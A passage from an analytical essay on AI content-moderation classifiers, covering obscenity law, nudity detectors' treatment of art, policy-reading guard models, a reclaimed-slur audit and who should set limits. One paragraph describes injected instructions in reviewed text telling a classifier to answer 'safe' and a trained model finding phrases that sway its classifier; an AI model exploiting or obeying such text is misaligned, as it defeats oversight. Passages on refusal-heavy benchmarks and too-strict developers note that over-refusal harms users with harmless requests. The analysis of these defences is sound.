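An off-the-shelf classifier applies the same standard everywhere without anyone having argued for it. Albert finds that payment companies have had a similar effect on lawful pornography. Mastercard's rules forbid images that are "patently offensive" and lack "serious artistic value". These criteria closely follow *Miller* and, unlike a nudity classifier, take artistic value into account, but the rules mention neither a community nor local law. Websites that depend on card payments have to comply wherever their users live.

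In *Pope v. Illinois* (1987), the Supreme Court held that community standards don't determine whether a work has serious value. A judge had told jurors to assess the value of some magazines as ordinary adults in Illinois would see it. The Court said jurors should instead ask whether a reasonable person would find serious value in the work as a whole, because a work's value doesn't depend on how much local approval it has won. Jurors may still use community standards to decide whether a work is patently offensive, but the separate test for value protects art that most people dislike. When raters decide a training label by majority vote, unpopular art has no similar protection.

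### Three classifiers look at art

*An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (Riccio, Curto and colleagues, 2024) tests how well three NSFW classifiers distinguish art from pornography: a version of NudeNet that labels whole pictures, OpenNSFW2 (based on Yahoo's detector) and Private Detector (released by the dating app Bumble). NudeNet's builders also relied on Yahoo's detector, first training NudeNet on 160,000 pictures that the detector had labelled.

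Don't Delete Art, a group that campaigns against the removal of art from social media, supplied 143 contemporary works showing nudity that online platforms had censored. The researchers added 3,173 nudes from WikiArt, an online collection, and 3,043 pornographic pictures from Reddit. They counted all the art as safe and all the Reddit pictures as unsafe. The last row of the table shows their own method, which uses CLIP.

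| Classifier | Censored art flagged | WikiArt nudes flagged | Pornography flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 34.7% | 8.0% | 95.8% |
| OpenNSFW2 | 47.9% | 35.8% | 94.7% |
| Private Detector | 21.5% | 7.4% | 72.2% |
| CLIP with ten phrases | 15.3% | 2.1% | 82.8% |

Private Detector flagged less art than the other two ready-made classifiers, but it also missed more than a quarter of the pornography, so it is more lenient rather than better at recognising art. Of the 143 censored works, all three classifiers passed 55 and flagged five. Whether the other 83 were flagged depended on the choice of classifier. The WikiArt pictures that all three flagged include a nude by Lucian Freud.

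NudeNet flagged 8.3 percent of WikiArt's female nudes and 5.5 percent of the male ones, and Private Detector showed a similar gap. OpenNSFW2 showed no significant difference. These gaps are much smaller than the largest gap Leu and colleagues found in everyday photographs. Women appear in 75 (93 percent) of the 81 WikiArt pictures that all three classifiers flagged. But the collection has about four times as many female nudes as male ones, so one would expect around 80 percent even if the classifiers flagged both at the same rate.

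The differences between artists were larger. All three classifiers flagged 11 of the 53 nudes by the painter Zinaida Serebriakova but only three of the 54 by Amedeo Modigliani. Riccio and colleagues take this as evidence of a bias against certain styles. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the poses and subjects may matter as much as the style. OpenNSFW2 also flagged about half of the female nudes from before 1800 and a fifth of those from 2000 onwards.

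The researchers then trained the classifiers further on WikiArt nudes and Reddit pornography. All three became at least 95 percent accurate on new pictures from those two sources, but they still flagged about 40 percent of the censored art. Private Detector's rate rose from 21.5 percent to 42 percent. The researchers conclude that the picture alone may not contain enough information. Another possibility is that the classifiers learned to tell paintings from photographs, since two thirds of the censored works are photographs or realistic drawings.

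The researchers gave CLIP five phrases for art, such as "Fine Art Nudity", and five for pornography, such as "Obscene Nudity", and classified each picture by which phrases it most resembled. This method beat Private Detector on all three sets. It passed far more of the art than NudeNet did, but missed 17 percent of the pornography, compared with 4 percent for NudeNet.

The added text described only the two categories. CLIP received no title, caption or information about where a picture would appear, so it could classify a picture only by whether it looked like art. The pornographic pictures it passed mostly showed women in refined poses and lighting, and none showed intercourse. It may therefore pass pornography that imitates a gallery nude and reject art in a blunter style. These results are a poor guide to how well newer vision-language models would do, because those models can read a caption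 or a statement of purpose along with the picture.

The test also doesn't measure obscenity. Albert notes that courts and commentators generally agree that the First Amendment protects most pornography. Even a classifier with a perfect score on this test would probably flag thousands of pictures that adults may lawfully publish.

### The age of the audience

Whether a picture is obscene can also depend on who sees it. In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold a Texas law that requires certain commercial websites with sexual material to verify that visitors are adults. States may keep children from seeing material that is obscene for minors, but they may not keep adults from seeing it unless it is also obscene for adults. The majority considered proving one's age an incidental burden on adults' rights.

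A nudity detector gives a picture the same score regardless of who will see it. An application can then account for age by showing some pictures only to verified adults. Accounting for age is harder in training, because an image generator trained without any pictures unsuitable for children will also be bad at drawing nudes for adult artists. A company may choose to train its generator this way, but a state may not limit adults to what is suitable for children.

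A 2023 Florida law makes it a crime to knowingly admit a child to an "adult live performance", which it defines using a version of the *Miller* test that refers to "the age of the child present". Hamburger Mary's, a restaurant in Orlando, cancelled its family drag shows and sued. A federal judge blocked the law, and in 2025 two of the three judges on an appeals panel agreed, finding the law too unclear about "lewd conduct" and about what is suitable for each age.

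When the full 11th Circuit reheard the case, Judge Robin Rosenbaum asked the state's lawyer how to decide what was appropriate at different ages: "Tell us how to do it," according to Bloomberg Government's *Florida Drag Show Ban for Minors Meets Wary Eleventh Circuit* (2026). The state gave no specific criteria. The court still lifted the injunction on August 4, 2026, by eight votes to five, as News From The States' *Florida's no-children-at-drag shows law upheld by federal appeals court* (2026) reported. The majority found it hard to imagine a performance that appealed mainly to prurient interest and still suited a child of any age. It also relied on an earlier Florida decision that had limited "lewd" to sexual conduct. A dissenting opinion called this "mess-around-and-find-out" law, because a venue can learn whether a show is illegal only by staging it.

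WUFT's *Federal appeals court allows Florida to enforce drag show law* (2026) explains that the state can now enforce the law, though the dispute isn't over. The ruling concerned the injunction, and the case went back to the lower court. Thirteen judges disagreed about whether the law's wording was clear, but each side published its reasons, and a higher court can review them.

### The law's own record

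The 2025 opinion in the drag-show case also describes how Florida had enforced older laws. Regulators accused one drag venue of a lewd exhibition although their agents had reported seeing no lewd acts. Another complaint alleged "graphic depictions of childbirth and/or abortion". From the regulators' photographs, the 11th Circuit panel thought the complaint referred to an act in which a performer in a white full-body suit pulls a pile of baloney out of a false stomach. The full court later replied that action under a liquor law was irrelevant to whether the new law was valid.

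Albert argues that the bias is in the obscenity test itself. In 1985, the Supreme Court distinguished prurient interest from "normal, healthy sexual desires", so what is obscene depends partly on what a jury considers normal. Into the 1990s, state courts ruled that some material showing two men was obscene, though Albert thinks it would hardly have caused a scandal if it had shown a man and a woman.

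*Disorderly Content* (Waldman, 2022) compares the moderation of sexual content on social media with the policing of gay life in the mid-twentieth century. American police used vague offences such as "disorderly conduct" and "lewdness" to arrest gay men and close the bars that served them. When bar owners challenged officers' ability to identify gay customers, lawyers for New York's liquor authority answered that this took no expertise, a position much like Justice Stewart's "I know it when I see it" in obscenity law. Waldman sees the same assumption in content moderation, where platforms rely on moderators with little training and on algorithms whose engineers may know nothing about the culture they are judging.

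Waldman describes an advertisement by the band Unsung Lilly that Facebook rejected as "sexually explicit" because its picture showed two women touching foreheads. When the band resubmitted it with a picture of a man and a woman in the same pose, Facebook approved it. In another of Waldman's examples, researchers found that YouTube had automatically removed advertising income from more than a third of videos with queer content in their titles.

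Much of Waldman's evidence consists of individual cases, partly because platforms refuse to share their data. The article also considers human moderators, user complaints and algorithms together, so it doesn't show how much of the problem comes from classifiers. It does give a reason to doubt that a classifier trained on past moderation decisions would be neutral. People applying *Miller* in place of the classifier might not treat LGBTQ people fairly either. But people the police arrested could sometimes challenge the law in court, while someone whose picture a filter removes from a training set will probably never find out.

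### The case for a stricter line

Candeub, a law professor and general counsel of the Federal Communications Commission who writes in a personal capacity, thinks American law permits too much. Candeub argues from history in an essay that the conservative Heritage Foundation published in July 2026. Cheap printing brought more pornography in the nineteenth century, and states responded with obscenity laws. Legislators later did the same for telephones, films and radio, generally with the courts' approval. But the Supreme Court struck down or blocked Congress's main efforts to regulate online pornography. Smartphones then removed the remaining practical limits, such as zoning rules for sex shops and parents who could see the family computer.

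In the 2004 decision that Candeub criticises most, the Court preferred filtering software to mandatory age checks because filters restricted adults less. Candeub replies that parents didn't keep filters up to date and that children easily got around them. Families could choose those filters and switch them off, but the user of an image generator can't undo a developer's filtering of the training data.

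Candeub also rejects the complaint that *Miller* is too vague, at least for hard-core pornography, arguing that only someone feigning ignorance could confuse *Ulysses* with a pornographic video, or group sex with pictures that explain breast-cancer screening. The Federalist Society's *Split Eleventh Circuit Panel Enjoins Florida Obscenity Law* makes a similar appeal to common sense. This reasonably answers part of Brennan's objection, because a test can be clear enough for most commercial pornography even if it is hard to apply to provocative art. But a classifier may struggle with distinctions that people find easy, and OpenNSFW2 flagged more than a third of the WikiArt nudes.

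The essay is less persuasive about harm. It says that widespread obscenity turns people away from marriage and leaves society "more debased and corrupt", but it is mostly legal history and discusses little evidence for that effect. Its argument about authority doesn't depend on this claim. Candeub wants elected legislatures to decide how much sexual material a society will accept. A reader who agrees can object when the makers of a free detector decide instead, because voters have no say over them.

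### Where the comparison fails

An obscenity conviction can send someone to prison, so the law has to leave a wide margin for error. A company that refuses to draw a nude does much less harm than a conviction does, and it may have good reasons to refuse far more than the law forbids. The maker of a drawing app for children needn't allow any nudity. A developer who adopted the *Miller* test as its only limit would have to let its image generator produce most kinds of pornography.

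In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down parts of a federal ban on virtual child pornography because they covered images that were neither obscene nor made by abusing real children. Candeub notes that nobody has yet tested this protection against highly realistic AI images. A developer should refuse to generate virtual child pornography whatever the courts decide. *Miller* is therefore more useful for its questions about context, audience and value than for where it draws the line.

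*Miller* also leaves out whether the person in the picture agreed to it, which matters a great deal for image generators. A realistic fake nude of a classmate can do serious harm even if a jury wouldn't find the picture patently offensive. Prosecutors have partly adapted. In a study of cases since 2015, which Candeub quotes, Jennifer Kinsley found that states increasingly use obscenity laws against people who make or share sexual images of others without consent. But the legal test still concerns the work and its audience, so it fits this harm poorly.

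A nudity classifier can't detect consent either. It could give the same score to an artist's nude self-portrait and to a fake nude that somebody else made of her, in which case any threshold would block both pictures or allow both.

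## Classifiers that read a written policy

A developer who disagrees with a trained classifier's decision about the playwright's monologue has no written rule to edit, because the classifier's rule is spread over its weights. The main technical solution is to keep the rule outside the model. The developer writes it in ordinary language, and a language model reads it each time it judges a text or picture. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the audio company Spotify, named this approach.

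According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), a classifier that learns from labels is never given the guidelines behind them. If a company changes a guideline, the old labels no longer match it, and Palla and colleagues note that relabelling is often impractical. With policy-as-prompt, the written policy is part of the classifier's prompt, so the company can edit that text and the next classification should follow the new version.

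### How gpt-oss-safeguard works

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 as two models of different sizes that anyone can download. ShieldGemma also takes a written policy, but Google trained it on a short list of harms, whereas OpenAI intends its models for any policy a developer cares to write. For the playwright's monologue, the steps would be:

1. The developer writes a policy, such as "Do not allow insults aimed at a real person. Allow insults spoken by a character in a play or story."
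2. The developer's software gives the model this policy together with the monologue.
3. The model writes out its reasoning and then states whether the monologue breaks the policy.
4. If the verdict is wrong, the developer reads the reasoning, looks for the words that caused the trouble, rewrites them and tries again.

The developer can start without labelled examples, and the policy does not have to be about safety. OpenAI suggests that a gaming forum could look for posts about cheating, or a review site could look for fake reviews.

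The developer doesn't control how the model interprets the policy. OpenAI first built an internal policy-reading classifier, called Safety Reasoner, and trained it by rewarding judgments that matched those of human experts. The public models follow the same approach, so they probably interpret a developer's policy much as OpenAI's experts would.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports the results of a test in which each model had to apply several policies to the same text. A model passed only if it classified the text correctly under every policy.

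| Model | Texts judged correctly under every policy |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, larger model | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, smaller model | 43.6% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss, larger model, without the safeguard training | 32.5% |

The scores are lower than the accuracy on each policy, because a single mistake counts as a failure. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies there were. If the errors were independent, a score of 46.3 percent would mean about 93 percent accuracy on each policy with ten policies, or about 86 percent with five.

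OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than one that reasons through a policy, and that this reasoning takes time and computing power. In areas such as biology and self-harm, the company therefore runs small, fast classifiers first and has Safety Reasoner review only what they flag, so content they miss is never checked against the written policy.

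The model's written reasoning may also be unreliable. OpenAI warns that it can contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect the policy in the prompt. A developer who relies on it may rewrite a policy sentence that had nothing to do with the verdict.

### Between the wording and the verdict

People who write moderation policies have usually tested their drafts on annotators, who tried out awkward cases and reported what was unclear. A language model will usually return a verdict even when the policy is unclear. Palla and colleagues point out that labelled data had another advantage, since a large number of examples could make up for a few misunderstandings. A prompt lacks this protection, and replacing its paragraphs with bullet points or altering its punctuation can noticeably change a model's verdicts. The developer still has to compare those verdicts with people's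 to find out whether the model is applying the policy as intended. Policy-as-prompt therefore still requires human labels, but for testing the classifier instead of training it.

The model may also receive instructions other than the developer's policy. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) describes an order of priority in which the model maker's instructions come first, then those of companies building on the model, then those of users. If a developer's policy permits something the model maker forbids, the model may follow the maker.

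The text under review can contain instructions too, such as a line telling the model to answer "safe". OpenAI tested a similar trick, in which a user tried to make the model say "access granted" against its instructions. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model resisted 73 percent of the time and the smaller one 51 percent, compared with 78 and 64 percent for the ordinary gpt-oss models of the same sizes. These were chat tests, so they are only a rough guide to how the models behave as classifiers. A model being trained on such a classifier's verdicts might also come across phrases that sway the classifier.

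### Adjustable strictness

Some developers may only want to make a guard stricter or more lenient, without writing a policy. Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label gives them two settings. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a finer scale, with a guard model that scores the severity of harm in each text from 0 to 100. Written descriptions define five 20-point bands, from benign to extreme. A developer can set the threshold at 20 for strict moderation, 40 for moderate or 60 for loose.

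The team tested this on 2,000 user prompts that people had graded for severity with help from a language model. The table shows F1 scores multiplied by 100. The last row, which isn't in the paper, follows from the share of prompts that count as unsafe at each level.

| Guard model | Strict | Moderate | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (8B), thresholds tuned for each level | 83.0 | 75.2 | 67.1 |
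| GPT-5, written instructions for each level | 71.0 | 77.6 | 71.3 |
| FlexGuard, thresholds of 20, 40 and 60 | 80.6 | 83.6 | 76.6 |
| FlexGuard, thresholds tuned for each level | 84.0 | 83.1 | 78.3 |
| A program that flags everything | 66.7 | 54.5 | 40.0 |

Ding and colleagues take Qwen3Guard's 16-point fall in F1 from the strict level to the loose level as a sign that it adapts badly to changing requirements. But half of the test prompts are unsafe at the strict level and only a quarter are at the loose level, and F1 tends to fall when there are fewer items to find. If a classifier always caught 80 percent of the unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 15 percent of the harmless ones, its F1 would drop from 82 to 71 without the classifier getting any worse. On a second test set, which contains chatbot answers, Qwen3Guard did worst at the strict level. FlexGuard had the best average on both sets,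 so the approach seems to help.

A severity scale still reflects somebody's ranking of harms. FlexGuard also labels the type of harm, so a developer could be strict about violence and lenient about sexual content. But if it gives the same score to a frank question about sexual health and a request for pornography, no threshold will separate them. FlexGuard learned its scores from another language model, which applied the team's written descriptions. Even after a correction, that model's ratings matched human annotators' ratings on only 72 percent of prompts and 65 percent of answers.

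### Image guards that follow changing policies

*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, a paper from the 2026 CVPR computer vision conference, tests whether image guards can switch between policies. Google's Gemini wrote the five test policies, which range from a very permissive one to one that forbids any picture of a kiss. People labelled the same pictures under each policy. The paper also introduces SafeGuard-VL, a guard trained with reinforcement learning to judge pictures against a policy.

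SafeGuard-VL averaged 45.6 across the five policies, or 49.4 with additional training on edited pictures. The general model it started from scored 48.7. On UnsafeBench, where OpenAI's content policy applies throughout, the fullest version of the guard scored 72.2 and the general model 41.7. Training therefore made the guard much better at recognising what one policy forbids, but hardly any better at changing its verdict when the policy changed. In the same paper, a model trained more narrowly, on examples labelled under the most permissive policy, passed every picture under all five policies.

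*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability more directly, with 265 pictures and 28 policies. For example, a photograph of a breast self-examination should pass a policy that allows nudity in medical settings and fail one for a family site. A model gets credit only if it judges the same picture correctly under both policies. A model that ignores the policy scores 0, and one that guesses by coin toss would score 25.

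| Model | Pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|
| SafeGuard-VL | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.6% |
| PolicyShiftGuard (7B), the team's own guard | 72.1% |

During training, the team showed PolicyShiftGuard the same picture under a policy that allowed it and one that blocked it, and penalised the guard unless it gave the picture a clearly higher "unsafe" score under the blocking policy. Without this penalty, the guard did much worse. When the policies were new to it, the guard kept most of its ability to change its verdict to match the policy, but its overall accuracy fell from 86 to 70 percent, compared with 90 percent for people.

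The most accurate version returns only a verdict and a category. When Song and colleagues trained the same model to write its reasoning first, its average F1 fell from 76.9 to 64.6. OpenAI's models give reasons, so developers may have to choose between an explanation and a more accurate verdict, at least for small image guards.

The policies in this test were also unusually precise. Three models recorded facts about each picture, such as whether it showed exposed genitals or a medical setting, and a program applied the policy to those facts to produce the correct label. A ban on "unethical" content couldn't be tested this way, because no program can determine what it covers.

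### An audit with reclaimed slurs

Reclaimed slurs are even harder to judge, because the facts needed to judge them may not appear in the post. They are also a timely test, since many sites will soon need a replacement for Perspective API, which Google's Jigsaw unit runs. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will remain active until December 31, 2026. Jigsaw cites lower demand for a separate tool of this kind and won't help customers move to another.

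Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested whether Perspective and eight possible successors could tell reclaimed uses from derogatory ones. Four of the successors were moderation systems (OpenAI's moderation service, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard) and four were general models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and WildLlama). The researchers used the 300 posts from IYKYK, which members of the targeted groups had labelled for Chance's earlier study, and treated the majority's answer as correct. About 59 percent of the posts were reclaimed uses.

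They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for matches that would happen by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

As with Fleiss' kappa, 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance, and a negative value is worse than chance. A program that labeled every post "reclaimed" would agree with the raters 59 percent of the time, but its kappa would be 0 because it could do that without reading the posts.

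Across all three slurs, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. Agreement was highest for the b-word, whose reclaimed use has spread well beyond the women it targeted, and lowest for the n-word, which Black speakers have reclaimed. On posts with the n-word, every system had a negative kappa except Llama 3.1, which reached 0.04. Systems built for moderation did little better or worse than the others.

WildGuard flagged all the reclaimed posts and nearly all the derogatory ones. The audit shows what could happen if somebody used it to filter posts for training data. It doesn't show that WildGuard fails at judging requests to a chatbot, which is what it was mainly designed to do. Llama Guard 3's published definition of hate is content that "demeans or dehumanizes people on the basis of their sensitive, personal characteristics". Chance and Chang argue that reclaimed slurs fall outside that definition,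 yet the guard flagged posts with the n-word and f-word at high rates even when the use was reclaimed. Here the guard misapplied a reasonably clear written rule.

Some of the low agreement may come from differences between what the models and the human raters were told. The raters had to assume that each post's author belonged to the targeted group. The basic prompt for the general models didn't include this assumption, and ShieldGemma, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard weren't given it either. Many of the same posts could reasonably be called derogatory if an outsider had written them.

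### Telling the models about reclaimed language

Chance and Chang then tried to steer the models by adding to their instructions. They added to ShieldGemma's hate speech policy a statement that reclaimed language isn't a violation. ShieldGemma's F1 for recognising reclaimed posts rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest gain of any system. The table shows the average change in the probability ShieldGemma gave that a post broke the policy.

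| Slur | Reclaimed posts | Derogatory posts |
|---|---|---|
| All three | −0.13 | −0.06 |
| N-word | −0.15 | −0.13 |
| B-word | −0.02 | −0.05 |

Across the three slurs, scores fell about twice as far for reclaimed posts as for derogatory ones, so the sentence had some of the intended effect. For the n-word, however, scores for derogatory posts fell almost as far as those for reclaimed posts, and for the b-word they fell further. Much of the gain in F1 came from scoring posts lower in general, which raises F1 when most of them are reclaimed. A program that labelled every post reclaimed would have had an F1 of 0.74, higher than ShieldGemma's with the improved policy.

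The general models were given definitions of "reclaimed" and "derogatory" and told to assume that the author belonged to the group. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 judged better with the new prompt, and the paper reports that OpenAI's moderation service did too. Llama 3.1 and WildLlama got worse. The prompt added the definitions and the assumption at the same time, so the experiment can't show which of them helped or hurt.

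The models' explanations changed more consistently than their verdicts. With the longer prompt, the models repeated its vocabulary whether they judged a use of the n-word derogatory or not. "Reclamatory", a word that appeared only in that prompt, became the most characteristic term in their explanations of why a use was *derogatory*. An explanation that quotes the policy may therefore be weak evidence that the model applied it.

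Chance and Chang used only 100 English posts for each slur and tried one set of added instructions. The systems they tested date from 2024 or earlier. Newer general models may well do better, since GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash followed policy changes much better than random guessing in the test by Song and colleagues. But in that test the relevant facts were visible in the picture, so the result doesn't show that a newer model could tell an insult from a joke between friends.

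### Who can correct a written rule

A developer can inspect and correct a written policy. In the audit, the systems that responded to new instructions were those that took their policy in the prompt. Chance and Chang count Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard as impossible to steer. That is slightly too strong for Llama Guard, because developers can switch off whole categories, according to *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*. But switching off the hate speech category would also let the attacks through.

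Other people can inspect the rule only if the developer publishes it. Neumann and colleagues note that some moderators prefer to keep their prompts private so that users can't easily get around them. A prompt is also easy to change without leaving a trace. Palla and colleagues list this among the obstacles to holding anyone accountable. If the playwright complains about a verdict from last month, the developer needs to know which wording was in use then.

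The model still decides how the policy's words apply to each case. If a developer copies Qwen's ban on "unethical" content into a prompt, the ban is no clearer, and the model will settle each doubtful case. Developers can reduce that discretion by naming exceptions and giving examples, but they may also start wording the policy to suit the model. Neumann and colleagues worry that communities will reword their rules to prevent a model's misreadings, and that the technology will thus begin to shape the rules.

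Many developers may keep using fixed classifiers for training data because of cost. PolicyShiftGuard takes about 0.16 seconds per picture, and Gemini 3 Flash takes about 6 seconds. Judging MONET's 103.8 million pictures one at a time would take PolicyShiftGuard about 200 days and Gemini 3 Flash almost 20 years. Developers can finish sooner by running many copies at once, but they still have to pay for the computing.

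A developer who later decides to permit the playwright's monologue can rewrite the policy in a minute, and a classifier that reads the policy can then apply the change. But a model already trained on the classifier's old verdicts may need more training before it will write such a monologue.

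## Who should decide

A developer can rewrite a policy in a minute, but that doesn't settle whether the developer should be the one to write it. The question is who may decide that a model must not produce some kind of lawful content, and what they owe the people affected. It arises for the playwright's monologue, an artist's nude and a joke that contains a reclaimed slur, but not for child sexual abuse material, which the law already forbids.

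Making a classifier more accurate can't settle who should decide what a model must not produce. Anyone who calls content harmful is describing it and also judging that it shouldn't exist, or at least that a model shouldn't make it. Suppose a classifier agrees with its labels on 99 percent of pictures, and the labels follow a policy that forbids any picture of a kiss, as one of the test policies for image guards did. The 99 percent shows that the classifier can find kisses, not that there is anything wrong with them. Hao and colleagues, the Google team that tested a filter on generated pictures, call the choice of what to filter "a normative governance decision".

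Facts still matter to the judgment. A chemist can say whether instructions for a nerve agent would work, and a woman can say what a fake nude of her has done to her life. Such evidence can show that a policy overlooks a serious harm or forbids something harmless. But somebody still has to decide how many harmless pictures a filter may block to stop one fake nude, because a test set can't determine that.

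### Delegating a task and delegating authority

A homeowner who asks a gardener to pull up the dandelions delegates a task, because she has decided what should go and can check that he did it. If she tells him to pull up whatever he considers a weed and never looks at the result, she has also delegated the authority to decide what grows in her garden.

A developer who uses somebody else's classifier may be delegating a task or delegating authority. She delegates a task if she has her own account of what the model should avoid, checks a sample of the verdicts against it, and would change or drop the classifier if they disagreed. Mu's team at OpenAI came close to this by writing their own rules and checking the grading model against hand-made labels. A developer who runs NVIDIA's image filter at the default threshold and never looks at a rejected picture has delegated authority. Vysotskyi's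 team largely did the same, since testing with a second detector only compared one outsider's line with another's.

Delegating authority is often reasonable. Patients let a surgeon make decisions during an operation, and the surgeon has relevant training, knows that the decisions are hers and can lose her licence. But nobody asked the people who sorted the Falconsai detector's pictures to decide what Stable Diffusion may draw, and they may not know that their sorting had this effect. In such a case, the developer has delegated a decision that nobody has accepted.

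### The case for ready-made classifiers

Small developers in particular have good reasons to use classifiers that others have built. For ShieldGemma, Google had three raters judge each of 15,000 texts. At half a minute per judgment, that would be 375 hours of work before anyone trained a model. Much of this work also means reading abuse or looking at disturbing pictures, and each developer who reuses a classifier spares more people from doing it. A classifier with fixed settings is also more consistent than tired moderators.

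Shared tools also make models easier to compare. A customer can't choose the safer of two models if each developer has used a different test. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *HELM Safety*, complained that developers reported results on a narrow, idiosyncratic set of tests. They cited a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which had been used to evaluate leading models by March 2024.

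A common test can still mislead the customer. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analysed the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks for the UK's AI Security Institute. Three factors, including how strictly a model refuses, explained most of the differences between models. So one model may outscore another partly because it refuses more, which doesn't help a customer with a harmless question.

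### One classifier used everywhere

Reusing a classifier also repeats its mistakes at every company that uses it. Suppose five companies each offer a chatbot, and each company's classifier wrongly blocks 10 percent of harmless requests and misses 10 percent of harmful ones. The table compares five classifiers that make their mistakes independently with one classifier shared by all five companies.

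| | Five separate classifiers | One shared classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that all five companies block a harmless request | 0.001% | 10% |
| Chance that at least one lets a harmful request through | 41% | 10% |

The average number of mistakes is the same in both columns. If one chatbot refuses to write a playwright's monologue, the playwright will almost certainly find another that writes it when the chatbots use separate classifiers, but every chatbot will refuse when they share one. Separate classifiers also help somebody who wants a fake nude of a classmate, because that person needs only one service that fails to block the request. Real classifiers make many of the same mistakes, so the actual difference is smaller than the columns show.

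This weakens the argument against reuse, at least from the classmate's side. She has a different reason to fear a shared classifier. Any wording that gets past it will work on every service that uses it until the maker fixes the classifier, though that one fix then protects her on all of them.

Her interest deserves as much attention as the playwright's. Mei (2026), in *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, cites a count of nearly 4,000 celebrities whose faces had appeared in fake pornography by March 2024, and describes apps that need only one photograph of the victim. Mei also points to children and teenagers whose attachment to chatbots ended in self-harm or suicide. Many people harmed by content that a classifier misses have never used the product, so they can't change its settings or switch to a competitor.

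Neither the playwright nor the classmate has anyone obvious to complain to. The developer can blame the classifier, and the classifier's maker can say that it published a general tool and didn't choose this use.

### The developer or the user

The developer has the simplest claim to decide, because it profits from the product and can fix it. If a restaurant serves a sauce that makes people ill, it is responsible to its customers even if another company made the sauce. This is a good argument for holding the developer responsible but a weaker one for letting it draw the line alone. A few employees would be deciding for millions of people, and they have a commercial reason to be too strict, since a shocking picture makes headlines and an unnecessary refusal seldom does. The developer can reply that people who dislike its line are free to use another model, but this only helps them as long as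 other models draw the line somewhere else.

Deployers and users know more about the setting in which a model is used. The maker of a children's drawing app and the teacher of a life-drawing class need different rules, and user-written policies let each set their own. But a user might also ask for a fake nude of a classmate, who has no say in the policy, so letting users decide requires a minimum standard that they can't lower.

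No setting can undo the filtering of training data, so a developer who wants to let the drawing teacher choose whether to allow nudes has to train a model that can draw them and then filter its output. If people can download that model, some of them will remove the filter.

### An expert standards body

A standards body could set the minimum. MLCommons, the non-profit consortium whose hazard list Meta adopted for Llama Guard, is a well-developed example. According to *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), it made an early version of its list over ten weeks, with input from the people who attended its working group's weekly meetings, and compared the result with 17 other lists. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, present the first full version, which has 12 hazards in three groups:

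- Physical hazards: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons.
- Non-physical hazards: non-violent crimes, hate, privacy, defamation and intellectual property.
- Contextual hazards: sexual content, and specialised advice on elections, money, health or law.

MLCommons intends the first two groups as a minimum for every model in every region. Anyone who applies the standard may switch off a contextual hazard that doesn't matter for their product, so an app for adults could allow sexual content.

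The definitions are much more precise than Qwen's ban on "unethical" content, because they describe both acceptable and unacceptable answers. An answer may describe sexual organs in clinical language. A character in a story may say things that a chatbot shouldn't say to a user, so the playwright's monologue would probably pass. Annotators must follow the policy regardless of their own beliefs, and must assume good intentions when a text is truly ambiguous.

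Peter Mattson, the president of MLCommons, compared such testing to the testing of cars and planes (insideHPC, *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark*, 2024). The comparison works best for hazards such as chemical weapons, where specialists know things the public doesn't and nearly everybody agrees on the aim. It works less well for hate, because an engineer who can measure what a crash does to a dummy has no special training in judging which jokes demean people.

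The working group's membership is a further difficulty. The group is open to all and makes its design decisions by consensus, but people who don't have time for its weekly meetings have no part in that consensus. Most participants are researchers and engineers. The paper's contributors include employees of Google, Meta, NVIDIA and Intel, many academics, and a few people from civic organisations. Mattson described the aim as product safety, "near-term, practical, business value oriented", in AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024).

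MLCommons publishes its definitions, so outsiders can criticise them, and developers may be stricter. But the minimum it sets could become hard to avoid. MLCommons' *AILuminate Global Assurance* (2026) announces a programme for evaluating the reliability of AI systems, with support from KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. MLCommons also contributes to international standards on testing AI and managing its risks.

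The benchmark uses several models to judge answers. Ghosh and colleagues explain that a single off-the-shelf evaluator could introduce bias, for instance by favouring its own maker's systems. MLCommons keeps the evaluator models secret because a developer who knew them could use them as a guard and score perfectly without being perfectly safe. This is a sound reason, but the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the evaluators make more mistakes about some groups than others.

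### A representative public

Researchers from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project have tried asking ordinary people instead. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), they recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region. The participants voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave, and after 30 votes they could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed statements they considered duplicate, nonsensical, hateful or irrelevant, which left 275.

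Software sorted the participants into two groups with different voting patterns. The researchers then scored each statement by how far both groups supported it:

consensus = share of group 1 that agrees × share of group 2 that agrees

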